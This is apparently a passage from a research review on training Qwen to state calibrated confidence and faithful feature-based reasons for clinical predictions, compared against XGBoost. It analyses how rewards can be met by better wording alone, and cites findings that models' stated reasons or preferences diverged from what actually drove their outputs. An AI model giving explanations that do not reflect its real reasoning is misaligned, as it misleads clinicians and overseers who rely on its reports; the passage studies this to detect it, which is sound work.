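Dasula and colleagues propose training Qwen's stated confidence instead of its reasons, though this has not yet been tried. They would use reinforcement learning or DPO, with a reward that penalises the gap between the confidence Qwen states and their calibrator's estimate of the probability that the prediction is right. After training, Qwen should be able to state a sensible confidence without the calibrator. They would then train on several tasks and check whether the confidence is still accurate on a task left out of the training.

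A small model can plausibly learn to state a better confidence. Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to do so, using the model's own consistency as the target. But the calibrator has drawbacks as a target. It identifies reliable predictions less well than checking whether Qwen's label matches XGBoost's. It also uses XGBoost's confidence and attributions, which Qwen would have to infer from the patient's record without the calibrator. Two of its other inputs, Qwen's confidence and Qwen's list of reasons, would change during training, so the calibrator might need repeated retraining.

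The reward would not directly improve Qwen's labels either. Suppose Qwen answers "no injury" and the calibrator gives that answer a 0.30 chance of being right. "Injury" then has a 0.70 chance, but Qwen would earn the full reward by keeping its label and stating a confidence of 0.30. With only two labels, switching whenever the calibrator judges Qwen's label probably wrong would raise accuracy from 68% to 77%, the share of patients for whom the calibrator correctly judges whether Qwen is right. XGBoost's accuracy was 82%. Training could also reward switching, but Dasula and colleagues do not propose this.

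### Rewards that better wording can satisfy

A clinic might instead reward Qwen directly for naming the same features as XGBoost. If $p$ is the probability that Qwen writes the label "injury" and $R$ is the reward for the list that follows, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{injury}]+(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{no injury}].$$

The reward favours a change in $p$ only if the two expectations on the right differ. When XGBoost's list is in the prompt, Qwen can copy it equally well after either label, so the expectations are equal and the reward favours neither label. Training might still change the label as a side effect, because the same parameters produce both parts of the reply, but the change would not necessarily be an improvement.

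If the prompt left out XGBoost's feature list, Qwen could not copy it. Qwen would have to learn which features XGBoost tends to rely on, but it could do so without using them in its own predictions. A second reward for correct labels would improve the predictions, but Qwen could still learn the labels and the lists separately. Atkinson and colleagues found something similar in models that reported their preferences inaccurately, whose choices and reports depended on different layers.

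Yi and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions depend on the features its reasoning mentions. They replaced features with "unknown", first those that the reasoning mentioned and then those it did not. If the reasoning is faithful, accuracy should fall much more in the first case. It did for the Qwen model trained on tree paths. The version trained on reasoning without paths mentioned an average of 14 of the 25 features in the Alzheimer's data, but hiding them hardly reduced its accuracy, and hiding the unmentioned features sometimes reduced it more. Yet this version was only 2.5 points less accurate than the model trained on paths, so accuracy and fluent reasoning would not have revealed the difference.

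The main results probably exaggerate how faithful the path-trained models are. The artificial training cases sometimes set features outside the path to "unknown", but never features on it, so the models were trained to handle missing features only outside the path. The comparison between the two versions of Qwen avoids this problem because it used a model trained without the artificial cases.

A test of this kind should also measure Qwen's predicted probabilities rather than its list of top features, using new patients and leaving XGBoost's list out of the prompt. Suppose that, after training, someone changes a patient's urea from high to normal. Qwen might correctly drop urea from its top five, as XGBoost would, but leave its probability of injury unchanged at 0.03. The test should also alter features by a different method from the one used in training, because the gains transferred poorly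 between attribution methods in the Llama experiments.

Two more models would help interpret the result. One, trained on the labels alone, would show how much training on outcomes achieves without any reasons. The other would be trained on the same labels, but with attributions shuffled between patients. If its predictions responded to urea just as well, the content of XGBoost's reasons would have added nothing.
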